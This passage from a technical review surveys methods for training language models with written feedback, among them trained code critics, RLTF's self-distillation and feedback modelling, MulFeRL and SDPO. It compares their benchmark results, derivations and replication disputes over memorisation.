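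The RLVR baseline had 16 attempts per task in training, twice as many as ExecuCritic, and also ran more programs in the tests, so running more programs doesn't explain ExecuCritic's gain. But this comparison doesn't count the computation used to train the critic and write its diagnoses. Critiques written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, may also have contributed to the gain, because the critic's initial training could include them.

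### Rewarding a critique for the repair it leads to

ExecuCritic rewards its critic for predicting test results, and CriticGPT learned from people's rankings of critiques. Neither approach checks whether a critique helps anyone fix the problem. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, made this the reward. For each critique, the model that wrote the original answer produces five revisions, and a judge model compares each revision with the original. The critique's reward is the average result:

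$$\mathrm{CU}(c) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{PS}(y_j, y_0)$$

Here *y₀* is the original answer, *yⱼ* is one of the *M* revisions, and PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, because its choice can depend on which answer comes first. A critique whose ten revisions had seven wins, one tie and two losses would get an average score of 0.75. The critic then trains towards a distribution of the same form as the RLHF posterior, with this average as the reward.

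The researchers compared this with training the critic on the judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. The table shows accuracy on MBPP after revision, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the critic.

| Source of the revised program | MBPP accuracy |
|---|---|
| No revision | 35.8% |
| Revision without a critique | 37.2% |
| Untrained critic | 39.3% |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | 39.0% |
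| Critic trained on resulting revisions | 41.1% |

Training on preferred critiques didn't help here. Similarly, across several kinds of task, human evaluators preferred these critiques to an untrained critic's but found the resulting revisions about equally good. Yu and colleagues report that these critiques often analysed the faults thoroughly but made vague suggestions.

The 8-billion-parameter critic did about as well when it judged the revisions itself instead of relying on the 72-billion-parameter judge, at least by GPT-4's assessment of the final answers. This suggests that the improvement didn't depend on having a judge far larger than the critics. Extra attempts also can't explain the advantage over revision without a critique, since each model produced a single revision in the test.

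For code, unit tests can replace the judge. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xie, Chen and colleagues had a critic model write several critiques of the same program. A coder model revised the program once for each critique, and the critique received a reward of 1 if the revision passed the tests and 0 otherwise. GRPO then made the successful critiques more likely. Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but training updated only the critic.

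On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the coder solved 7.9% alone, 8.4% with advice from an untrained critic and 11.8% with advice from the trained one. It solved 10.7% with advice from GPT-4o, so the trained critic wasn't relying on a stronger teacher. Repeated revision helped more with the trained critic. After five rounds, the coder solved 16.2% with the trained critic and 9.2% with the untrained one.

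Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues had fine-tuned the critic on critiques written with access to test results. Revision with this version's critiques fixed 3.5% of the programs but broke 3.0%, leaving almost no net gain. After reinforcement learning, revision fixed 4.7% and broke 0.9%. Much of the benefit came from critiques that led the coder to break fewer correct programs. The improvement on MBPP+, a set of easier tasks, was only one point.

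### Critics that advise a fixed coder

More recent work has applied trained critics to longer tasks. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands over many steps. Every five or ten steps, the critic reviewed the agent's work and suggested what to do next. They were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. For each of six agents, the best critic raised the share of issues resolved, with gains ranging from 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points.

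The critics learned from critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger Anthropic model, so the gains depend partly on its knowledge. The researchers told Opus to give only general guidance and no code. When they allowed it to be specific, agents copied its suggestions, and in 23 of 50 issues more than 30% of the lines in the agent's final patch came directly from Opus. Under the stricter instructions, this happened in one issue of 50. A critic that writes the solution is acting as a second coder, so its success is weak evidence of the value of criticism.

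The effect of adding an untrained critic varied by agent. The agent GLM-4.7-Flash resolved 21.6% of issues alone, 29.8% with an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic and 35.8% with the trained version, so more than half of the gain came from adding the critic before any training. For GPT-OSS-120B, the untrained critic lowered the rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained one raised it to 34.8%. The critic setup also reminded agents to submit their work when they were running out of steps. This may have especially helped GLM-4.7-Flash, which submitted a patch in only 36% of its runs without a critic. Gandhi and colleagues reported the result from the better of the two advice frequencies for each combination, which slightly favours the critics. Extra spending doesn't account for all the gains, because some agents finished in fewer steps and cost less in total even with a critic.

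In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their critic from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write mathematical proofs, a task that involves breaking a goal into smaller ones. The critic lists what a program must do, where the draft falls short and which unusual inputs to check. One task was to count the three-digit even numbers that can be made from a set of digits. For the digits 0, 2 and 2 the answer is two (202 and 220), but the draft also counted 022. The critic identified the missing rule, that the first digit can't be zero, and the coder only had to add it.

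SCOPE's reward includes the improvement in the program's test score between the draft and the revision. It also includes the critique's similarity to one by DeepSeek-V3 and a quality rating from GPT-5.2, so stronger models influenced the training. The coder, Qwen3-Coder-30B, stayed fixed.

| Tasks solved | LiveCodeBench (175 tasks) | BigCodeBench Hard (148 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 36 | 51 |
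| With the untrained critic | 64 | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning of the critic | 62 | 62 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 69 | 63 |

On LiveCodeBench, the untrained critic accounts for 28 of the 33 additional tasks solved, and all the training combined accounts for the other five. Because the training tasks came from earlier versions of LiveCodeBench, Zhang and colleagues regard BigCodeBench as the better test of whether the critic's skill carries over to other tasks. On BigCodeBench, rewarding the critic for successful repairs added only one solved task.

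## Learning from corrected second attempts and predicted critiques

A trained critic can help a coder improve a program, but users mostly want a good answer on the first try, without a critic. Song and colleagues study this gap in a setting they call Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF), where the model gets written feedback during training but not in use, and the goal is to improve its first attempts.

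The obvious approach is to reward the attempts both before and after a critique. One experiment tested this with GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using critiques by the much larger Qwen3-235B. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about which characters are lying, the trained model got 64% of second attempts right but only 35% of first attempts, compared with 37% of first attempts after ordinary GRPO without critiques. On puzzles about the shortest path through a grid, 84% of second attempts were right, but only 38% of first attempts were right after either kind of training.

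The exception was the third puzzle, Binary Matrix, which asks for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero. Rewarding both attempts raised first-attempt accuracy to 95%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary GRPO. Skill at using feedback can therefore carry over to first attempts, but it didn't do so reliably.

### Rewarding two attempts or one

In RLTF, the policy reads a prompt *x₀* and writes a first attempt *y₀*, and the critic comments on it. The prompt, the attempt and the comment together form a second prompt, *x₁*, from which the policy writes a second attempt *y₁*. Both attempts are graded on the original task. The obvious approach maximises the sum of the two rewards:

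$$J_{\text{two}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x_0, y_0) + R(x_0, y_1)\right]$$

The quantity that matters in use is the reward for an answer to the original prompt alone:

$$J_{\text{single}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_0)}\left[R(x_0, y)\right]$$

A policy can raise the first quantity just by getting better at following comments. The formula doesn't make a comment's content affect what the model writes when it has only *x₀*. Song and colleagues propose two ways to create that effect, and each adds a training target to ordinary reinforcement learning on the two attempts.

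### Training first attempts on second attempts

The first method, self-distillation, treats the second attempt as a demonstration for the first. In the example of adding the three lowest positive numbers, the model writes the version with the filter after reading the comment, and training makes that version more likely given the task description alone. For *N* pairs of attempts at the same task, the weights move in the direction

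$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \,\nabla \log \pi(y_1^i \mid x_0)$$

The gradient ∇ log π points towards weights that make the second attempt more likely, and *Aᵢ* is the attempt's advantage.

GRPO would normally compute the advantage by comparing each second attempt with the average of the second attempts. This fails when feedback works well, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes. When each second attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *N* get the same reward is

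$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

If critiques lead to a correct answer 95% of the time, all eight samples in a group will be correct about 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. At a 99% success rate, the share rises to 92%. The model therefore learns less from the corrected answers as the critiques become more reliable.

The solution is to subtract the average reward of the first attempts from the reward of each second attempt. Suppose one of eight first attempts passes and all eight second attempts do. Each second attempt then has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, whereas subtracting the second attempts' own average would give zero. The advantage shrinks as first attempts improve and disappears when the model no longer needs the feedback. There is still no update if every first and second attempt fails.

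Song and colleagues also considered subtracting only the reward of the first attempt in the same pair. They expect this to be noisier, and it would ignore pairs in which both attempts passed, even though the second might still be worth copying.

### Why the method drops importance weights

The second attempts come from a model that has seen a comment, while the training target is a model that hasn't. As in the derivation of ILF, importance weights could correct for the difference. Each second attempt would get the weight

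$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)}$$

With these weights, the average update would be exactly right for the single-attempt objective. But a whole answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the logarithm of the ratio averaged about 0.13 per token, a difference of around 14%. Over whole answers it averaged 142, a factor of more than 10^61, so a few samples with extreme weights would dominate any estimate.

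The weights made training unstable even when limited to a fixed range, so the researchers left them out. Leaving them out biases the update towards text that the model would write only after reading a critique. Their prompt for the second attempt probably reduces this bias, because it asks for a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique or the earlier attempt.

ILF's rule of keeping only correct refinements is a special case of this method, with the weights dropped and the reward itself used as the advantage, so a correct second attempt counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Suppose one of eight first attempts and six of eight second attempts pass. The ILF rule trains the model only on the six. Self-distillation gives the six an advantage of 0.875 and the two failures −0.125, so the model also learns to avoid the failed corrections. In the experiments, self-distillation worked better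 than adding imitation of correct second attempts to reinforcement learning. The experiments tested the ILF rule within RLTF, not the 2023 procedure with its separate refinement model and human comments.

### Training the model to predict critiques

The second method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to write the critic's comment when shown the task and an attempt. Its loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, with the comment *c* as the target text:

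$$\ell_{\text{FM}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{h} \log \pi(c_h \mid x_h, y_h)$$

The index *h* counts the attempts. Training maximises the two-attempt reward minus λ times this loss, where λ = 0.2. This combines Weston's forward prediction from 2016 with reinforcement learning on a model that writes its own answers.

Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict critiques can make a model better at solving problems because it trains internal representations that both tasks share. When successes are rare, rewards give a very noisy estimate of how to change those representations. At a 1% success rate, it takes on the order of 100 attempts to find even the direction of a single component of the update. The successes may also provide little information about some of the changes that would help. A critique provides a target for each of its tokens, even when the attempt failed.

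A mathematical analysis of a simplified model supports the argument. It covers early training, when the attempts still come from the original policy, and shows that predicting comments can change parts of the representation that rewards hardly affect, provided the comments are varied enough. It doesn't prove that these changes lead to higher rewards.

Feedback modelling also lets the model criticise itself in use, by writing a draft, predicting what the critic would have said and revising accordingly. The researchers tested up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose more with feedback modelling than with reinforcement learning alone, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds. On MATH500, rewarding self-critiques for leading to correct revisions added little unless the model also learned to predict the critic's comments.

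### Results on puzzles, mathematics and writing

The table shows the quality of first attempts, without any feedback. The two MATH500 rows correspond to different sets of training problems, DAPO and DeepMath.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
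| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

None of these are code benchmarks. The methods would apply to programs, but these results can't show how much they would help there.

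The gains were large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics, where the better method beat the better version of GRPO by four to six points on MATH500. On AIME 2024's 30 problems, the leads were at most three points, which is less than one problem. The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, and the researchers note that feedback helped most where training and test tasks were similar. Language models graded the writing, so those scores depend on the graders' preferences.

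Feedback modelling did better on puzzles and MATH500, and self-distillation did better on writing. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques are easier to predict in mathematics and reasoning, and that second attempts are easier to imitate in creative writing because seeing a critique changes the model's output less.

They also tested Feedback Descent, a method that uses comments to improve the model's prompt instead of its weights. It scored 8.25 on LitBench, ahead of both versions of GRPO, but barely changed the results on the puzzles.

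### How much the critic taught the model

Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a single sentence stating whether the attempt was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. This is more direct evidence than the ILF experiments, because the model still had its second attempt and lost only the explanation.

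The explanations, however, came from a much stronger model and sometimes contained the answer. In one shortest-path puzzle, the learner claimed that no route existed. The critique listed every cell on a valid route, which made it nearly a demonstration, and the second attempt only had to convert the cells into "right, down, down, down". The critic was told to give hints but was not forbidden to give the solution. The test puzzles were new, so copying answers couldn't help on them, but the learner may have picked up the stronger model's way of solving puzzles. In their study of critique fine-tuning, Wang, Yue and Chen controlled for this by also training on the stronger model's own answers, but the RLTF study has no such comparison.

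With ordinary GRPO, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" to these puzzles regardless of the grid, but feedback got it unstuck.

A correct second attempt isn't always a good example to copy. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle with five characters, the first attempt was criticized for trusting one character's statement without proof. The second attempt spent most of its 14 steps on how one might approach the puzzle, then gave the right answer without deriving it. There were only 32 possible answers, so it may have been a guess. The reward depends only on the final answer, so self-distillation would reinforce the empty reasoning too.

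### MulFeRL and feedback for failed groups

RLTF asks for comments on failed attempts even when other attempts at the same task succeed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, reserve comments for tasks on which all eight attempts fail, since this is where GRPO learns nothing. GPT-4o reads the failures and writes one comment on what mainly went wrong and how to fix it. The model makes eight new attempts with the comment inserted at the start of its reasoning, and the next step depends on how many pass:

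- If some pass and some fail, GRPO trains on the differences between them.
- If all pass, GRPO would again have nothing to compare, so a second loss makes the new attempts more likely relative to the earlier failures.
- If all fail, the model gets another comment. If the third set of attempts also fails, there is no update.

The second case is the vanishing signal that Song and colleagues identified. MulFeRL and RLTF's self-distillation both address it by comparing attempts made with feedback to attempts made without it, but MulFeRL leaves the comment in the prompt when it trains on the new attempts, while self-distillation removes it. The RLTF results suggest that training with the comment in the prompt may do little for first attempts, yet MulFeRL's first attempts improved considerably. The studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

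The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics, science and general reasoning benchmarks. The models received no feedback during evaluation. GPT-4o wrote the comments for every method that needed them.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| RLTF feedback modelling | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| Critique-GRPO (uses critiques to refine answers) | 42.8% | 63.7% |
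| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

Here feedback modelling did no better than GRPO with one model and beat it by 1.5 points with the other. A team with a competing method ran this comparison and may not have found the best settings for its rivals. Still, the results suggest that the large gains on puzzles don't carry over to every task or model.

Li and colleagues also varied the source of the comments for Qwen3-4B. GRPO, which uses no comments, scored 61.2% on the same benchmarks.

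| Source of comments | RLTF feedback modelling | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model | 58.4% | 61.3% |
| An untrained copy of Qwen3-4B | 59.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 68.4% |

MulFeRL uses more computation than GRPO because it makes extra attempts at hard tasks. But when the smallest model wrote the comments, MulFeRL still made extra attempts and did no better than GRPO, so the quality of the comments seems to account for much of the gain. With comments from a copy of the model itself, MulFeRL still beat GRPO by more than four points, so it doesn't need a stronger teacher. Feedback modelling did better than GRPO only when one of the GPT-4o models wrote the comments, which adds to the doubt about how much of RLTF's success came from its critic.

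### Feedback from the environment

Agents that use tools or play games can learn from what happens after each action, without a separate critic. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model reads the outcome of a failed attempt, writes a reflection on what to change and tries again. Reinforcement learning trains both attempts and the reflection. The model also learns to imitate its second attempts without seeing the reflection. As in ILF, it imitates only the successful ones, but here the model writes the feedback itself.

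In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, the researchers withheld the rules and gave a reward only for solving the level. Qwen3-4B reached an average reward of 0.06 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.87 with the new method. Olmo-3-7B reached 0.04 and 0.20, respectively. The researchers gave ordinary reinforcement learning twice as many first attempts per task to keep computation similar. Gains were smaller on a question-answering task, where rewards were less sparse. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains on the model's reflections themselves, which removes the need for a successful retry.

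*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence for code and combines the two ideas behind RLTF. The agent learns to predict what the environment will return after each action, such as a tool's output. It also learns to match the predictions it makes about its own action after seeing the result. Neither part uses rewards. On AppWorld, where agents operate applications by writing code, Qwen3-8B trained this way completed 3.6 percentage points more tasks than with GRPO and 10.7 points more than with SDPO, a self-distillation method that doesn't train the model to predict feedback. Guo and colleagues conclude that showing the model feedback is not enough to make full use of it. Their result supports feedback prediction on tasks that involve code, but the feedback is program output, not critiques.

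### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Feedback can also serve as a label. The model learns to produce each output given the feedback that output received, and is later prompted for an output that deserves good feedback. LETI did this with its "good" and "bad" markers and error messages. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) places methods that condition on whole critiques at one end of a range and methods that reduce judgements to a single number at the other.

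*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts a worse answer labelled "Bad" and a better one labelled "Good" into one training text. The model is trained to predict the answers but not the labels, and after training it is given prompts that end with "Good". Evaluators preferred its summaries to those of a model trained with RLHF in 45% of comparisons, preferred the RLHF model's in 31%, and called the rest ties. But the labels were made from human ratings using fixed templates, so the training data contained no comments on particular outputs. More descriptive labels made little difference. Evaluators preferred the descriptive version 15% of the time and the simplest one 11%, and called 74% of comparisons ties. Small models did slightly worse with this method than with supervised fine-tuning.

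The feedback-conditional policy in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* uses free text. A model learns to produce an output *o* from the task *x* and a comment *c* on that output, which in theory leads to the distribution

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

This has the same Bayesian form as the RLHF posterior, except that the probability of the comment replaces the exponential of the reward. When the model is used, the prompt includes a favourable comment, such as one that calls the solution accurate and clear. In a second stage, the model generates answers to prompts with favourable comments, new comments are collected on those answers, and the model is trained on the results.

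The model learned to produce answers that fit the comment in its prompt. Its accuracy on MATH500 was 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74% of its answers included code.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.0% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO reached 38.4% using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano, which also wrote the comments. Text feedback therefore worked as well as scores here, with no clear gain from its extra detail. Critique fine-tuning with these brief comments lowered accuracy to 9.1%, so a method that worked well with GPT-4o's detailed critiques can fail badly with cruder ones.

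Labelling also uses a comment less directly than correction does. If the model's programs never filter out negatives and zero, its training data will contain many programs labelled with that fault and none labelled as free of it. The researchers hope that a model can combine what it learns from mixed comments to produce an output better than any it has seen. In RLTF, the comment helps the model write a program without the fault.

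When the favourable comments in the second stage included praise for conciseness, answers became shorter with each round and training became unstable. The researchers had to remove comments about length.

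## Feedback applied token by token, and the dispute over its gains

Learning from corrected second attempts requires generating them and training on the full text of each, regardless of which part mattered. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains on the first attempt instead. The model writes a program and receives feedback, such as an error message. It then recomputes the probability of each token in that program with the feedback in its prompt. If the feedback makes a token less likely, training makes that token less likely without the feedback too.

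### On-policy distillation

SDPO adapts distillation, an older technique in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities. A student trained only on the teacher's texts gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the text, and the teacher provides its own next-token probabilities at each position. In a review of this research, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) note that this provides a signal at every token but requires running a larger model alongside the student throughout training.

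Self-distillation uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher copy, or self-teacher, differs only in that its prompt contains privileged information, which is text the student won't have when deployed. In SDPO, this is feedback on the student's attempt. A closely related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), appeared within days of SDPO and gives the teacher a reference solution from the training data. Much of the later criticism concerns OPSD on mathematics problems, so it applies only partly to SDPO on code.

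### How SDPO assigns credit

For a task *x*, a program *y* and feedback *f*, the SDPO loss adds up the divergence between the two copies at each position *t*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \text{stopgrad}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\right]\big)$$

Both copies see the tokens already written, *y* up to position *t*. The "stopgrad" operator makes training treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Without it, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

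Minimising this loss amounts to reinforcement learning in which every possible next token *v* has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In the program that adds the three lowest positive numbers, the faulty version follows the first `lst` with a dot, and the corrected version follows it with an equals sign. Without feedback, the model might give the dot a probability of 0.6 and the equals sign 0.4. With the comment about negatives and zero in its context, it might give them 0.1 and 0.9. The dot's advantage would then be log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and the equals sign's would be log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.8. After the dot, the model would probably predict `sort()` with or without the comment, so those tokens would have advantages near zero. GRPO would give every token of the failed program the same negative advantage.

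Hübotter and colleagues give a real example from Qwen3-8B. Asked to return all numbers from 1 to *n*, the model wrote `range(1, n + 1)` and received the feedback "Don't include n." The probabilities changed mainly where the code sets the end of the range, although the model had not seen a corrected program.

In the coding experiments, the feedback resembled the reports of the programming site LeetCode, giving the type of error, the line and the input that caused it. But the teacher's prompt often included something more informative, a correct program from another of the model's attempts at the same task. The published template leaves out the error report when such a program is available. SDPO therefore learns partly from error reports and partly from the model's own successful programs.

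Rescoring a program is much faster than generating a new one because the model can process all the program's tokens in parallel. But the method needs some protection against instability. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, training eventually broke down, and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy peaked at 49.3% with a teacher whose weights slowly followed the student's, and at 48.8% with one whose weights never changed.

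### Results on LiveCodeBench

The main coding evaluation used the 131 contest problems in the latest part of LiveCodeBench, version 6. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's programs passed all the tests when the prompt contained no feedback.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's successful programs | 42.7% |
| SDPO | 48.8% |

SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many programs. The fine-tuning baseline, which is close to ILF, received the same kinds of feedback as SDPO and generated twice as many programs over the same number of training steps, but finished six points lower. On these problems, at least, applying the feedback to the model's own tokens worked better than imitating refinements.

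The researchers also varied what the teacher saw. The last column gives the student's accuracy within 60 training steps.

| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct program by the model itself | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Test output and correct programs | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| The same, plus a copy of the attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

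Test output alone did no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% in 80 steps. Combining it with correct programs scored 5.7 points higher than using correct programs alone, probably because error messages are still available on tasks where every attempt fails and there is no correct program to use. Including the failed attempt hurt performance because it biased the teacher toward that approach. Verma found a similar effect in small models that retried after seeing their failed code.

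Another ablation separated the effect of the feedback's information from the effect of assigning credit precisely. When the researchers averaged a program's token advantages into one number, making the signal as coarse as GRPO's, the method still beat GRPO. Giving an advantage to one token at each position worked better, and giving one to each of the most likely alternatives at each position worked best.

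With Qwen3 models, SDPO's lead over GRPO was slight at the smallest size, 0.6 billion parameters, and grew with scale. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. A model that can't use feedback in its prompt makes a poor teacher for itself, which fits the earlier evidence that small models gain little from critiques. Mixing the two methods' advantages, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's, helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model considerably but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

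### The same problems in training and validation

Hübotter and colleagues used all 131 problems for both training and validation. They ran training with a random half of each problem's tests and validation with the full set, including that half. They present this as the usual arrangement on coding platforms, where users see some tests and the site keeps others private.

The arrangement can detect a program that handles only the tests used in training. It can't show whether the model has become better at programming, because the model has already practised on every problem in the validation set. The model trained with GRPO had the same practice, so comparing the two methods fairly measures how quickly each learns a fixed set of problems. The researchers' comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that scored 40.5% on the public leaderboard, is much less informative, because that model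 presumably hadn't practised on these problems.

### SDPO on new programming problems

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment but trained on half of the LiveCodeBench problems and kept the other half for the final evaluation. They also held back some of the tests for the training problems, to distinguish overfitting to particular tests from overfitting to particular problems. They trained three models for 200 steps, with four runs for each method. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

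| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems, held-back tests | SDPO, training problems, training tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 | +23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 | +22.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 | +18.3 |

SDPO made large gains on the problems it had trained on, and most of those gains remained when its solutions were scored on tests held back from training, but they disappeared on new problems. A program that passes half of a problem's tests is usually correct, so holding back the other half does little to detect whether a model has memorised how to solve the problem. SDPO also produced fewer distinct solutions to each training problem than GRPO did, which Adhinarta and colleagues take as another sign of memorisation.

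The original result replicated under its own conditions. After 80 steps, roughly the length of the original training, Qwen3-8B scored 48.6% on the training problems with SDPO and 43.8% with GRPO. But GRPO was still improving, and with both Qwen models it overtook SDPO after about 160 steps. With Olmo, SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems. On new problems, SDPO already trailed GRPO after 80 steps with all three models, so stopping early wouldn't have put it ahead.

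GRPO's gains were also mostly specific to the training problems. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 25 points on those problems and 3.7 on new ones. The training set, half of LiveCodeBench v6, had only about 65 problems, too few to expect much general improvement from any method. The experiment removes the main evidence that SDPO makes models better at coding, but it doesn't show what SDPO would do with thousands of varied tasks. Hübotter and colleagues had listed larger training runs on many kinds of task as future work.

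Two other studies involve code. In the AppWorld experiments by Guo and colleagues, SDPO's task completion rate was about seven points lower than GRPO's. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with OPSD on competition programming. Accuracy rose early, then fell as the length limit cut off more and more answers. The teacher was given worked solutions rather than error messages, so this is evidence about self-distillation on code but not about feedback from running programs.

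### Whether the updates point towards higher reward

Adhinarta and colleagues also examined the direction in which each method changes the weights. The case for self-distillation assumes that a teacher with privileged information behaves like an improved policy, one that shifts probability from failing outputs to successful ones. The ideal version has the same form as the RLHF posterior:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(y)\,\exp\left(R(y)/\beta\right)$$

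Distilling from this ideal teacher would be equivalent to following the reward. Substituting it into the gradient of the KL divergence, with the teacher fixed, gives

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\log Z - \frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\right]$$

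The log *Z* term drops out because it is the same for every output, and raising some probabilities must lower others by the same total. The remaining term is the negative gradient of the average reward, so reducing the divergence raises the average reward. If real self-teachers resembled the ideal one, their updates should point in roughly the same direction as updates that increase reward.

The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each method's update and the GRPO update computed on held-out problems. The similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. A small enough step improves held-out performance only if the similarity is positive.

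| Model, on LiveCodeBench | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.121 ± 0.011 | −0.167 ± 0.063 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.070 ± 0.042 | 0.013 ± 0.112 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.422 ± 0.091 | 0.062 ± 0.028 |

For Qwen3-14B the error ranges overlap, so only the other two models show a clear difference. SDPO's updates were also far more consistent from run to run than GRPO's. Self-distillation therefore produced the low-noise signal its designers wanted, but that signal was only weakly related to success on new problems. The measurement covers only the first step from the untrained model, so it is not direct evidence about later training.

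### Searching for the answer to one hard problem

Overfitting doesn't matter when the aim is to solve one particular problem. Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO for this purpose by training Qwen3-8B on one LiveCodeBench problem at a time until an attempt passed. They used nine problems so hard that 64 attempts by the original model had less than a 3% chance of including a success. GRPO can't learn until an attempt succeeds, so any progress before then has to come from the test output.

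| Method | Chance of a solution within 2,750 attempts |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling from the original model | 41.5% |
| Conversation with all recent feedback in the prompt | 35.6% |
| SDPO | 53.2% |

SDPO was the only method to solve one of the problems, which it first did on attempt 321. The teacher's initial accuracy was zero on most of these problems, even with the feedback in its context, yet its token probabilities still helped the student improve.

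SDPO's advantage varied by problem. On a wider set of 19 hard problems, which included the nine, repeated sampling needed fewer attempts on average for eight, while SDPO was more than ten times faster for two. Some of the benefit may also come from pushing the model away from an approach that keeps failing, regardless of the feedback's content. Training on error messages from other problems would show how much that content matters. Even so, this is the best evidence that SDPO can learn something from feedback on code that pass/fail rewards don't provide.

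### Science questions and tool use

Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO without written feedback, using only the model's correct answers as privileged information. On questions from four sciences and a tool-use task, all with separate training and test questions, SDPO averaged 70.2% against 66.6% for GRPO, and its answers were about a third as long as GRPO's.

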